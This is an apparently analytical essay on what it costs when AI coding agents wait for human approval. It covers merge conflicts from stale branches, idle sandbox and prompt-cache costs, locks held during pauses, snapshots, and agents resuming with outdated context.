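In a build conflict, the combined program no longer compiles. For example, one change makes a function require an extra input, while another adds a call to that function in its old form. The two edits can be in different files, so Git finds no overlap. In many programming languages, a compiler catches the mistake immediately. In others, the error appears only when the program runs that line.

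In a semantic conflict, the combined program runs but does the wrong thing. Suppose a colleague changes the shop's price function to include tax. Meanwhile, an agent writes an invoice page that takes the price from that function and adds tax. Each change is correct by itself, but together they charge customers tax twice. A reviewer who reads the agent's change at 13:20 sees a sensible invoice page. Only a test that checks the total on a complete invoice, run on the combined code, would reveal the problem.

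### What Uber measured

The clearest evidence that waiting makes merging riskier comes from Uber and predates AI coding agents. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) studied the code for Uber's iPhone and Android apps. In one week before Uber built the system the paper describes, the iPhone app's main branch was "green", meaning it compiled and passed all its tests, only 52% of the time.

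The team counted a conflict as real only when a change passed its tests alone, the changes before it worked together, and adding it to them broke the main branch. Testing each change separately can't catch this. When two changes touched the same parts of the code at the same time, the chance of a real conflict was 5%. With 16 such changes, it was 40%.

If every other change had the same independent chance p of conflicting with a given change, the chance of a conflict with at least one of k others would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. In a group of 16 changes, k is 15, so a p of 5% gives 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. That is well above the 40% that Uber observed, so the conflicts were not independent.

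Conflicts probably bunch together because some changes touch code that everyone uses and others don't. Suppose half of all changes have a 10% chance of conflicting with each other change, and the other half have none. For two changes, the average chance of a conflict is 5%. With 15 others, each risky change has a 79% chance of a conflict and each safe one has none, so the average is 40%. Uber's changes surely don't divide this neatly, but the example fits both of its figures. A long wait may therefore be harmless for many changes and likely to cause conflicts for the rest.

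Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also used a year of data to compare how far a change lagged behind the latest main branch with how often it broke that branch. The risk rose with the lag, and changes that were one to ten hours behind had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the branch.

The wait causes only part of that risk. If the low figure is for one-hour-old changes and the high figure is for ten-hour-old ones, nine more hours added about ten percentage points, and a good part of the risk would have remained even with very quick approval. An engineer's change also ages while the engineer is writing it. An agent that finishes in half an hour has a much fresher change at that point, so the wait for approval accounts for most of the change's age.

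A reasonable guess is that 15% of changes that wait four hours break the main branch. If each breakage holds up ten developers for half an hour, at $100 an hour each, it costs $500. That averages $75 per change, more than four times the $17 review. Finding the faulty change can take much longer than half an hour. Before one release of Uber's app for riders, engineers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they slowed the app down, and engineers spent several hours finding the ones responsible.

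### Conflicts in agents' pull requests

Merge conflicts are common in agents' unmerged pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, started with 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents and selected 142,652 that had never merged. They tried merging each closed pull request into the main branch as it stood when the pull request closed, and each open one into the current main branch. They could complete the test for 107,026 pull requests, of which 27.67% had a textual conflict. The median conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files.

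The rate ranged from 15% for GitHub's Copilot to 32% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex supplied 69% of the sample, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex. The other four agents had a combined rate of 18%.

Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged pull requests because, after a merge, Git no longer has a record of conflicts that somebody fixed along the way. The unmerged ones were about 15% of the pull requests in their original set. If 28% of those were in conflict, roughly 4% of all the agents' pull requests were both unmerged and in conflict. An unknown number of others had conflicts that somebody resolved.

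A conflict can also develop after a maintainer has decided against a change. If the maintainer loses interest on Monday and closes the change three weeks later, any conflict that developed in the meantime as the main branch changed counts toward the 28%. Ogenrwot and Businge cite another study in which merge conflicts accounted for only about 1.1% of rejections of agents' pull requests. Much of the difference probably arises because a pull request can be in conflict when it closes without having been rejected for that reason.

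*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) examined 60 agent pull requests, half of which had merged. Of the 30 that failed, ten failed over disagreements about design, seven because the work was incomplete, and only two because of a breakdown in coordination, the category closest to a merge conflict. This also suggests that conflicts create repair work much more often than they stop a change from merging. But they sometimes do stop one. Ogenrwot and Businge describe a pull request to OpenAI's Codex project that its contributor abandoned after failing to resolve the conflict.

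### Does the conflict rate rise with the wait?

Waiting doesn't appear to be the main cause of conflicts, because the agents whose pull requests wait longest don't have the most. Nachuma and Zibran found that the median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex, nine hours for Devin, an agent from Cognition, and 13 hours for Copilot. Yet Codex has the highest conflict rate in Ogenrwot and Businge's data, and Copilot has the lowest.

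This comparison is rough because the decision times cover only popular projects and include merged pull requests, which the conflict data leave out. Codex's average time to a decision was about 19 hours, so a minority of its pull requests waited much longer than the rest, and the unmerged ones may be among them. Still, the differences between agents must come largely from other factors, such as task size or the kinds of projects that use each agent.

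Neither Ogenrwot and Businge nor Xu and colleagues report how conflict rates change with how long a pull request has been open. Ogenrwot and Businge's dataset records the relevant dates, so someone could calculate this. Until then, the best estimate of the effect of delay comes from Uber's engineers.

Xu and colleagues studied the slightly different question of whether agents' pull requests conflict with one another. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 public projects from December 2024 to July 2025, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same project. The team then picked one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two changes. They could test 716 of the pairs.

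The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. Pairs from different products were rare, and only 115 were available to test.

The 19.8% rate for pairs is about four times Uber's 5%, even though Uber counted only changes that touched the same parts of the code and the agents' pairs weren't limited this way. The public projects may be smaller, so two changes are more likely to overlap. Some pairs may also be rival attempts at the same task, because a person can ask an agent for several versions and keep the best one. The types of conflict fit this explanation, since in 15.1% of cases both changes created the same new file with different contents. Such conflicts don't need resolving if the team wanted only one of the versions.

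Multiplying out the pairwise rate would overstate the risk of conflict in the running example, for the reason seen in Uber's result. If each of 23 other changes had an independent 19.8% chance of clashing with the waiting one, a conflict would be almost certain.

All these pull requests come from agents of 2025 or earlier. Current agents are far more capable, which should help them fix conflicts but does less to prevent them, since two well-written changes to the same lines still conflict. To avoid conflicts, an agent needs to know what others are working on, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the agents they studied lacked this awareness.

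### How fast a main branch can move

Uber's system was built for thousands of changes a day, and at least one company now merges far more. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure seems to describe the busiest day, since the company's chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9.

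Even the lower figure is nearly seven times the rate in May. During a four-hour wait, about 420 other changes would have merged at the May rate and about 2,800 at the early September rate. Suppose one in every thousand touches the same part of the code as the waiting change, and each of those has Uber's 5% chance of a real conflict. The waiting change's risk of a conflict would then rise from about 2% at the May rate to about 13% at the September rate. The company would have to cut the wait to about 35 minutes to bring the risk back to 2%. The true increase may be smaller, because the code base is also growing fast, which makes any two changes less likely to touch the same code.

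Most companies are nowhere near this scale. According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the company, which sells software for monitoring other software, went from about 30 merges to about 74 on its busiest weekdays as its engineers adopted AI. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes. If conflicts between changes had caused most of those incidents, incidents should have risen faster, because doubling the number of merges while approval takes just as long quadruples the number of possible conflicts. At a few dozen merges a day, ordinary mistakes probably cause more incidents than stale branches do.

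### Keeping a waiting branch up to date

A team can reduce the risk by merging the main branch's latest changes into the waiting branch. The agent can do this itself, often without a conflict, but the tests have to run again because the combined code hasn't been tested. A person may also have to approve the change again, since some projects cancel an approval when the branch changes.

Some teams require a branch to include the latest main branch before it can merge. When the main branch is busy, this rule is wasteful or even impossible to meet. In the running example, a merge every ten minutes leaves 23 other waiting branches out of date. If the agents update all of them after every merge, each approved change causes 23 extra test runs. At 30 minutes a run and an illustrative one cent a minute for the machine, the extra runs cost $6.90 per change, compared with 30 cents for testing it once.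 And since the main branch changes three times during each test run, no branch is up to date when its tests finish.

Updating each waiting branch only when its approval arrives saves money, but any conflict then comes to light after the reviewer has already read the change. An inexpensive compromise is to try the merge without running any tests, as Xu and colleagues did for their pairs. A team could do this for every open pull request each time the main branch changes, and ask the reviewer to look first at those that have begun to conflict.

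Updating a branch can also disrupt its review. One common method, rebasing, rewrites the branch as if its author had started from the latest main branch. The author must then overwrite the published copy, which Git calls a force push, and a reviewer halfway through the change loses their place. Nachuma and Zibran found that pull requests with a force push during review were less likely to merge, even after accounting for size and agent. The finding doesn't establish that the force push was the cause.

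typesanitizer recalls in *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke* that Facebook used server-side rebasing to stop developers from competing to get their changes in first. When a change arrives, the server moves it onto the latest version of the code, so its author doesn't have to keep trying to merge it.

The machines that run tests are already under strain. Anthropic says that source control, builds and automated testing are now its bottleneck. According to Willison's post, its tests alone fetch a copy of the code about 25 million times a day. That is at least 800 copies for every merged change, because one change sets off many tests and plenty of tested changes never merge. Demand is growing outside Anthropic too. GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running tests and other automatic jobs. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying its use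 rose from a billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion in one week of April 2026.

### Merge queues

A merge queue holds approved changes and tests each one together with those ahead of it. If changes A, B and C arrive in that order, the queue tests A on the current main branch, B on main plus A, and C on main plus both. A change merges only if its combined test passes, which keeps build conflicts and any semantic conflicts the tests can detect out of the main branch.

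Testing changes one at a time is very slow. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 changes arrive in a day and each needs 30 minutes of tests, the last one waits more than 20 days. Running the three tests above at the same time avoids this delay if A passes. If A fails, the queue has to discard the results for B and C and test them again without A.

Uber's SubmitQueue uses a statistical model, trained on earlier changes, to estimate how likely each change is to pass and to clash with the others. It then runs the tests it will most probably need. With three changes, seven combinations might need testing, but only three will matter in the end. With ten changes, 1,023 combinations might need testing. The model was right 97% of the time.

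Uber's engineers tested their merge queue, SubmitQueue, by replaying real changes at up to 500 an hour and comparing it with an ideal system that knew every outcome in advance. With 500 test machines, the typical change took 1.26 times as long as in the ideal system. With 100 machines, it took 2.56 times as long. A queue that assumed every change would pass took about nine times as long, and more machines didn't help because each failure wasted the work queued behind it. Uber's main branches had stayed green since SubmitQueue launched.

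A merge queue greatly reduces the cost of stale changes. Each change that fails in the queue goes back for repair instead of holding up ten developers. If 15% of changes fail and need a second ten-minute review, those reviews cost an average of about $2.50 per change, compared with the $75 estimated above. They also cut the reviewer's output from six new changes an hour to about 5.2.

After an agent repairs a failed change, the change waits another four hours for approval and can go stale again. If 15% fail each time, the average change is delayed by an extra 42 minutes. Most changes have no extra delay, but those that fail wait more than eight hours in total.

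Merge queues can also cause delays. Uber's queue kept changes in order of arrival, so small changes that conflicted with a large one had to wait until the large one had merged or failed. When a queue breaks, nothing can merge. An engineer at mabl (2026), a software-testing company, writes that his team has lost a day at a time to a broken merge queue, because none of the code its agents write can ship.

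### Agents that resolve conflicts

Merge conflicts may seem unimportant if an agent can repair a stale change in minutes. At Anthropic's volume, people can't be doing most of the repairs. If 5% of its 17,000 daily merges each needed ten minutes of human attention, that would take about 140 hours a day.

Little research measures how often agents resolve merge conflicts correctly. Ogenrwot and Businge offer their dataset for testing automatic resolution but don't test it, and Xu and colleagues only suggest that resolving conflicts would use more of an agent's budget. Still, the required accuracy can be roughly estimated. Suppose 20% of changes conflict, an agent resolves every conflict, tests catch half of its mistakes, and each mistake that gets through costs $1,500. The agent's errors then cost $150 per change multiplied by its error rate. Having a person reread every resolved change costs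 about $3.30 per change, averaged over all changes. Skipping that second reading saves money only if the agent is right at least about 98% of the time, assuming the person would catch every remaining error. If the person reads only the resolved part, which might take three minutes, the agent has to be right more than 99% of the time.

In the discount example, an agent that knows why each side changed the number may be able to choose sensibly. The choice is harder when one pull request has edited a file that the other has deleted, which Xu and colleagues found in 26.8% of conflicts. The two versions don't show whether the edit should move somewhere else or disappear with the file. The agent has to learn the purpose of both changes from their descriptions, or ask someone and wait again.

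Textual conflicts are easier for agents to start resolving because Git marks exactly where they are. Most build conflicts also produce a useful error message. Semantic conflicts produce no signal unless a test fails, so even an agent that is excellent at resolving conflicts may never detect them. Improving the tests would therefore help more with semantic conflicts than improving the agent's ability to resolve them.

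### Small changes and modular code

The data support engineers' common advice to avoid conflicts by keeping changes small, but only for very small changes. Ogenrwot and Businge found conflicts in 9.9% of pull requests with a median of two changed lines, but in nearly 30% of those with a median of 25 lines. The rate levelled off at 32% to 33% for medians between 46 and 185 lines and fell slightly for larger changes.

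LinearB's median agent pull request, at 89 changed lines, is on that plateau, and its median pull request written without AI, at 26, is almost there. Splitting a 180-line change in half might even make a conflict more likely. Each half would still have a conflict rate of about 32%, and if the two were independent, the chance that at least one conflicted would be 54%. Smaller changes are quicker to read, which may shorten the wait, but they are not much less likely to conflict while they wait unless they are tiny. Tiny changes may also be safer for reasons other than size, such as touching documentation that nobody else is editing.

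Arranging the code so that changes affect separate parts of it looks more promising. SubmitQueue divides the code into units and works out which units each change affects, including those that depend on the ones it edits. Two changes that affect no unit in common can merge without waiting for each other. In Uber's simulations, this check cut the slowest waits by up to 60% even for the ideal system. The iPhone app's units depended on one another so heavily that most changes overlapped, so the engineers expected a larger gain in code with more independent parts.

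In the earlier example, half of all changes were risky and the chance of a conflict among 16 changes was 40%. If a better code layout reduced the risky share to a quarter, the chance would fall to 20%, even if approvals took just as long. A team can get some of the same benefit by giving its agents tasks in different parts of the program. It will have to separate the work on the main source code, since 84.4% of the conflicting files that Xu and colleagues found were source files. Only 3.9% were lists of outside packages, which tools can often regenerate.

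## Does a paused agent keep using computing resources?

When an agent stops mid-task to ask for approval, its sandbox may stay open, the servers running its AI model may keep its processed context stored, and the agent may still occupy a test environment that others need. In the cost formula, c is the hourly cost of holding these resources, and it matters mostly for agents that stop partway through a task.

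### What an idle sandbox costs

Cloud companies have largely stopped charging for idle processors. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers microVMs, small simulated computers that each run one agent session. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, AWS charges nothing for a microVM's processor while the agent waits, as long as no background program is using it. It still charges for memory. Under the first version of the service, a gigabyte costs $0.00945 an hour, so a microVM using four gigabytes adds 15 cents over a four-hour wait. The second version charges $0.0169 but takes back idle memory after two minutes. If it recovered nearly all of that memory, the same wait would cost about one cent.

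AWS also rents out whole machines for agents. It charges the full hourly price, plus a management fee, from when a machine starts until it stops, whether or not the agent is working. InfoQ (2026) reports that the firm eCorpIT concluded microVMs can be cheaper for agents with long idle gaps.

Other companies charge nothing for the wait. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fee of $0.08 per hour for running a hosted agent, excluding time spent waiting for a person to confirm an action. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, doesn't charge for paused ones or count them toward a customer's limit on simultaneous sandboxes. Alibaba Cloud charges 0.5 yuan an hour for running sessions, so even a four-hour wait billed in full would cost two yuan, or about 30 US cents.

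The earlier calculation for parallel agents used a hypothetical price of ten cents an hour for a stopped sandbox. An ordinary sandbox currently costs much less than that.

### When approval arrives after the time limit

The larger risk is that the sandbox will no longer exist when the person answers. Providers set time limits so that forgotten sandboxes don't run forever, and many default limits are much shorter than four hours.

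| Service | Charge during the wait | Time limit | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS microVM | Memory only | 15 minutes idle by default, 8 hours in total | The session can restart on a new machine, with its files if the team has set up storage |
| AWS whole machine | Full price | Up to 14 days | Files on a separately billed disk |
| E2B, default setting | Full price | 5 minutes unless the customer extends it | Nothing |
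| E2B, set to pause | Nothing once paused | None while paused | Files, memory and running programs |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Nothing | 30 days for the sandbox's files | The conversation, until somebody deletes it |

E2B's time limit starts when the sandbox does, so the software controlling an agent has to keep extending it. If the software stops extending it while the agent waits, E2B destroys the sandbox and everything in it when the limit expires. A customer can change one setting to have E2B pause the sandbox instead.

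On AWS, a developer can raise the idle limit from 15 minutes to eight hours. But according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, a microVM's total lifetime is also limited to eight hours, and nobody can reset that limit once the machine has started. An agent that asks a question at 17:00 and gets its answer at 9:00 the next day has waited 16 hours, twice as long as any microVM lasts. AWS can start a new machine for the same session. Programs running on the old machine are lost, but AWS says files, installed packages and build results can survive the change.

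Cloudflare, another provider, warns in a preview of its documentation that references to old processes and terminals no longer work after an idle stop. The developer's software has to save whatever it needs to restart the job, such as the command, its working folder and its settings.

Suppose the agent in the running example has worked for ten minutes when it asks to download a package, and its sandbox disappears during the four-hour wait. Repeating the work takes only about ten minutes. But if nobody recorded the developer's answer, the agent has to ask for permission again and may wait another four hours. An agent can avoid most of this loss by saving its unfinished changes to a branch before it asks.

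### The model server's memory

The agent's model runs on other computers, which also store data called the key-value cache between steps. The model reads its context as tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The cache holds a large set of numbers that the model calculates for each token and uses again each time it writes another one.

The cache can fill most of the memory of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, each storing 2,048 two-byte numbers per token. That is about 328 kilobytes per token, so a context of 200,000 tokens takes up 65.5 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte GPU. Many newer models store less per token, but the total still grows with the context.

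When an agent pauses, the server can keep this data on the GPU, where it takes up space that other requests could use. It can also move the data to cheaper memory and bring it back later, which takes about 1.3 seconds each way at 50 gigabytes a second. Or it can delete the data and process the context again when the agent resumes.

InferCept, a 2024 research system, was a response to servers that treated every pause as the end of a request and recalculated everything afterwards, even when a tool replied almost immediately. At each pause, it estimated how much GPU capacity each option would waste and chose the least wasteful one. Its developers reported 1.6 to 2 times the throughput of existing systems.

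Keeping the agent's 65.5 gigabytes of data on the GPU during a four-hour wait would cost nearly $10 at an illustrative $3 an hour for the GPU, far more than processing the context again. So a model provider will eventually move or delete the data of an agent waiting for a person.

*Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the wait for more reasoning. Whenever an agent acts, the method starts four extra lines of reasoning to check the agent's assumptions, recall earlier constraints, prepare for likely results and suggest alternatives. When the result arrives, these stop and pass on their notes. In a timed replay, the method cut the median time per task by 10.9%.

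The method suits waits of seconds or minutes. Sun and colleagues keep at most five notes of up to 25 words from each line of reasoning, for a maximum of 500 words in all. The model could write that much early in a four-hour wait, so the remaining hours would add nothing.

### What an expired prompt cache costs

A model provider's customers don't see the GPU memory, but they pay to reuse its contents. A model retains nothing between requests, so an agent sends its entire context again at every step. With a prompt cache, the provider stores the results of processing that context and charges much less to reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text.

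Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes two cache lifetimes, five minutes by default and one hour at a higher price. Each use of the cache resets its lifetime. After the cache expires, the model has to process the whole context again on the next request, even if the person's answer is a single word.

On Claude Fable 5.2, reading a million tokens from the cache costs $0.20, while processing them again and storing the result for five minutes costs $10. Resuming an agent with a context of 200,000 tokens, about 150,000 words, therefore costs four cents after a two-minute pause and $2 after a four-hour pause.

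| Model | Resuming after two minutes | Resuming after four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.04 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.04 | $1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.02 | $0.50 |

The higher price is the same whether the wait is six minutes or four hours. At this context size, five separate requests that each wait six minutes would cost about $10, while one request that waits four hours costs $2. An agent can therefore save money and interrupt people less often by collecting its questions and asking them together.

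Even a two-minute wait for approval can outlast the cache, because the cache's timer starts when the model receives a request and keeps running while it writes its reply. If the model spends four minutes working out that it needs permission, the person has about one minute to answer before the cache expires.

The extra cost of a late answer has fallen in dollars but risen relative to the cost of a timely one. On Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the same context costs $0.30 to read from the cache and $3.75 to process again, 12.5 times as much. On Fable 5.2, processing it again costs 50 times as much as reading it from the cache. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms the $0.20 price for cache reads.

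Expired caches can also slow down a whole team. Anthropic doesn't count cache hits toward a customer's rate limit, which caps how much text the customer can send in a given time. If a reviewer comes back at 13:00 and answers 24 waiting agents at once after their caches have expired, the agents send 4.8 million tokens that all count toward the limit, and some may have to wait again.

### Keeping the cache alive

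How long an agent's cache lasts depends partly on how the customer pays. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* says the main conversation's cache lasts one hour for subscribers within their plan's limits, but five minutes for customers who pay by usage. For most requests from helper agents, it lasts five minutes under either plan unless the user changes the setting. Agents working in separate copies of the same project don't share a cache, so if 24 of them are paused, each one's cache must be rebuilt separately once it expires.

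Software can keep a cache alive by sending requests that generate no output. For the context above, sending one every four minutes adds up to 59 requests in four hours. At four cents each, they cost $2.36, which is more than the $2 it would cost to process the context again.

With the one-hour cache, four refreshes are enough. The longer lifetime adds $1.20 to the cost of storing the context, the refreshes add 16 cents, and the final read adds 4 cents, for a total of $1.40. That saves 60 cents if the agent waits for hours. An agent that gets its answer within two minutes wastes the extra $1.20, so the one-hour cache pays off only if at least two-thirds of agents wait for hours.

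Providers have begun to design for longer pauses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports 1-hour duration for prompt caching* (2026) describes the longer cache as partly for agents that need more time between steps. DeepInfra, which hosts AI models, sells guaranteed cache retention for five minutes or an hour. OpenAI's minimum cache lifetime is 30 minutes by default, with a 12-hour option that is long enough for a four-hour wait.

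OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a context for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. For one long wait, the two options cost about the same, because processing the context twice at the lower rate also comes to 2.5 times the normal price. The 12-hour option lets the agent resume faster, and it saves money if the agent has to wait again.

Google charges by the hour to store cached tokens. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the price until the end of 2026 is $0.50 an hour per million tokens, so storing 200,000 tokens for four hours costs 40 cents. Processing them again would cost 15 cents, and reading them from the cache costs 1.5 cents. Storage therefore saves money only if the wait is shorter than about 80 minutes.

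A cheaper approach is to shorten the context before the wait. While the cache is warm, the model can read 200,000 tokens for four cents and write a 5,000-token summary for 20 cents. Restarting from 20,000 tokens of instructions and summary costs another 20 cents, so the total is 44 cents instead of $2. If the agent summarizes only after the wait, it has to process the full context first, which removes most of the saving. The agent also loses any detail the summary leaves out, so this approach works best when the remaining work is simple.

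### Locks and shared machines

A paused agent does far more damage when it holds something others need. Suppose an agent needs a person's approval to refund a customer. It opens a transaction (a group of database operations that succeed or fail together), locks the customer's account and asks for approval. Every other program that tries to change the account has to wait until the person answers. If that takes four hours, the customer can't update a delivery address during that time.

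Database programmers have known for decades not to hold a lock while waiting for a person to respond, because a typical transaction takes milliseconds and a person may be away much longer. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a setting that disconnects programs that leave a transaction open and idle for too long.

The usual alternative is called optimistic locking. The agent reads the account, notes that it is at version 7, and closes the transaction without locking anything. When approval arrives, the agent tells the database to make the refund only if the account is still at version 7. Otherwise, the database rejects the update, and the agent has to reread the account and perhaps request approval again. In the cost formula, this replaces the holding cost, c × W, with the expected rework, p(W) × R. Pull requests already work this way, since nobody locks the main branch while a change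 waits.

Sometimes a paused agent holds a whole machine that other agents need. If a team has one test environment and each task needs it for ten minutes, the environment can serve six tasks an hour. If each agent also keeps it during a four-hour approval delay, each task occupies it for four hours and ten minutes, and capacity falls by 96%, to 0.24 tasks an hour. Starting more agents only lengthens the queue.

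Even if only one task in ten needs the environment, a team that starts six tasks an hour adds 0.6 tasks an hour to that queue, and the environment can clear only 0.24. By the end of an eight-hour day, about three tasks are waiting for it. The 27-task calculation does not apply here because the tasks are no longer independent.

Agents can hold up one another's work even when none of them is waiting for a person. Cursor's engineers reported in early 2026 that they had let many agents coordinate through a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them claiming the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, which slowed twenty agents to the output of two or three. The engineers then tried a version of optimistic locking, which was simpler and more reliable but didn't solve all their coordination problems. If an agent had stopped to wait for a person while holding the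 original lock, all the others could have been stuck for hours.

Reserved GPUs have the same problem at a higher price. An agent might finish the first stage of an experiment on a machine with eight GPUs and ask whether to start the second. At an illustrative $3 per GPU per hour, the machine costs $24 an hour while the agent waits. A four-hour wait costs $96, more than five times as much as the $17 review. A company that has already paid for the machine under a long contract pays nothing extra, but it loses whatever else the machine could have run.

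The agent can usually avoid these costs by asking for approval before it claims the machine, or by saving its results and releasing the machine before it asks. A lock that expires after, say, 15 minutes gives some protection when the agent does neither.

### Snapshots and durable execution

A paused agent can keep its work without keeping a machine running. The software can save a snapshot of the agent's sandbox to storage and shut the sandbox down. E2B's version saves the files, memory and running programs, so the agent can continue from the same point. Novita AI, a rival, reported that an older version of its software took about four seconds per gigabyte of memory to pause and one second to resume. At that rate, a four-gigabyte sandbox would need about 17 seconds, which is too long for a brief pause but trivial compared with a four-hour wait. Storing 14 gigabytes of files and memory for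 four hours, at an illustrative 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, costs about a fifth of a cent.

Durable execution instead logs every completed step outside the sandbox, so a new machine can continue from the last step. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains why the company adopted this design for its hosted agents. Developers often run an agent's controlling program in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) as its files, so the run is lost if the container fails. Anthropic now logs every model call, tool call and result, and runs the controlling program separately from the sandbox, so it can replace the log, the program or the sandbox without disturbing the other two.

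A log takes up much less space than a snapshot, but it doesn't contain running programs, and the agent may need a separate copy of its files. If an agent took an action outside the sandbox before it stopped, such as sending an email, the software must reuse the recorded result when the agent resumes, because running the step again would send a second email. If the machine failed after sending the email but before logging it, the software can't tell from the log alone whether to send it.

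These methods do make an ordinary sandbox almost free to hold, and a team that pays for idle machines for hours has probably chosen the wrong settings. They don't help with everything the agent was using:

- The model provider's cache expires on its own schedule, so an agent whose sandbox wakes in one second may still pay $2 to process its context.
- Novita AI notes that pausing interrupts network connections, so the agent may have to reconnect to databases and log in to websites again.
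- If the agent held a database lock through one of those connections, the database may have released it. The agent's context still records the lock as its own, and acting on that could overwrite someone else's work.
- A claim in a shared file or booking system has the opposite problem, because it stays in place until somebody removes it.

The snapshot also preserves the information exactly as it was when the agent stopped, which may no longer be true.

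### The bill beside a reviewer's pay

The cost formula treats the holding cost as a steady hourly rate, but an expired cache or a deleted sandbox adds a fixed cost once the wait passes a limit. The formula needs another term that is zero before the limit and constant after it.

For the examples above, a single wait adds these costs:

| | 2 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
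| Four-gigabyte sandbox on AWS, first version, with the idle limit raised | under $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.15 | $0.30, then AWS shuts it down at 8 hours |
| Extra cost of processing 200,000 tokens on Fable 5.2 | $0 | $1.96 | $1.96 | $1.96 |
| Eight GPUs at $3 an hour each | $0.80 | $24 | $96 | $384 |

At the illustrative $100 an hour, the $1.96 for an expired cache equals about 70 seconds of the reviewer's time. If answering within five minutes would make the reviewer lose more than 70 seconds of concentration, letting the cache expire is cheaper. On Sonnet 5.5, the break-even point is about 17 seconds.

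The opposite policy makes sense for the GPUs. After about 42 minutes, they cost as much as the ten-minute review. The sandbox would take 19 days to cost that much, and AWS doesn't allow it to run that long. A reviewer with 24 requests waiting should therefore first answer any agent holding a lock or an expensive machine, and can leave the others until a convenient break.

If a reviewer approves 48 tasks in an eight-hour day, and each task pauses once midway for long enough to lose the cache, the pauses add about $94 to the model bill, compared with $800 for the reviewer's time.

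## Does the agent resume with outdated information?

While an agent waits, other people and programs can change anything it has already read. Outdated information in the agent's context, called stale context, adds to p(W), the chance that work goes bad during the wait.

### A four-hour pause, step by step

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, use a small shop program to demonstrate the problem. The program offers free shipping on orders above a certain total. An agent read the settings file when the threshold was 100. An edit the agent didn't see then lowered it to 50, and the agent later decided that an order of 60 did not qualify.

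With an approval delay in the middle, the same mistake might happen like this:

- At 9:03 the agent, which is building a banner for the shop's home page, reads the settings file and finds a threshold of $100.
- At 9:10 it asks for permission to download a package and stops.
- At 11:00 a colleague lowers the threshold to $50 on the main branch.
- At 13:10 the developer approves the download. The agent's context still contains the old file, so it writes a banner offering free shipping on orders over $100.

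Git merges the banner without a conflict because the agent never edited the settings file. Unless a test or a reviewer catches the mistake, customers see the wrong figure.

Reading the file again may not help, because the copy in the agent's sandbox still shows $100. The agent has to fetch the current main branch. For information kept elsewhere, such as a supplier's price or the status of a bug report, the agent only needs to make a new request. Test results depend on the version of the code, so tests that passed at 9:08 don't show whether the main branch passes them at 13:10.

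The agent's context doesn't record how long an approval took. The approval is the next text after the request, whether it arrives four seconds or four hours later. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that models can receive timestamps in their instructions but have no basis for estimating how long a user takes to respond.

### What TicToc measured

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models look things up again when enough time has passed. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in which an agent uses a tool, for example to check a hotel's free rooms, and the user later asks something that depends on the result. The model can answer from the old result or use the tool again.

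Each conversation has three versions with different timestamps. They differ in the gap before the user's last question, and the gaps are longer for information that changes slowly:

| Type of information | Example | Typical short gap | Typical medium gap | Typical long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes from time to time | Hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
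| Changes constantly | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

A four-hour approval delay would be a long gap for stock orders and a trivial one for baggage rules.

For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should check again or answer directly. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 versions on which the judges were confident. A model's score is the average of how often it checked when people wanted a check and how often it answered directly when people thought that was fine. A model that always checks gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

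The 18 models were from 2024 and 2025, and included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and several versions of Qwen and Llama. Without timestamps, the best scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, some of the larger models improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models used their tools more often once they had timestamps, even when people saw no need to. Stating the elapsed time, so that the model didn't have to subtract, raised the scores of a few models by at most four points and made no difference for most.

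Models also checked more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar. If the same is true of approvals, an agent that pauses for approval after ten minutes of work, with a short history, is less likely to check than one that has worked all day, even if both wait four hours.

A general reminder to be aware of the time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Further training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models of at most eight billion parameters on pairs of responses, one of which people had preferred. They trained on 50 of the dataset's 76 scenarios and report very large gains for all five models on the other 26. The weakness therefore seems to come from a lack of training rather than a fixed limit of such models.

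### Do newer models do better?

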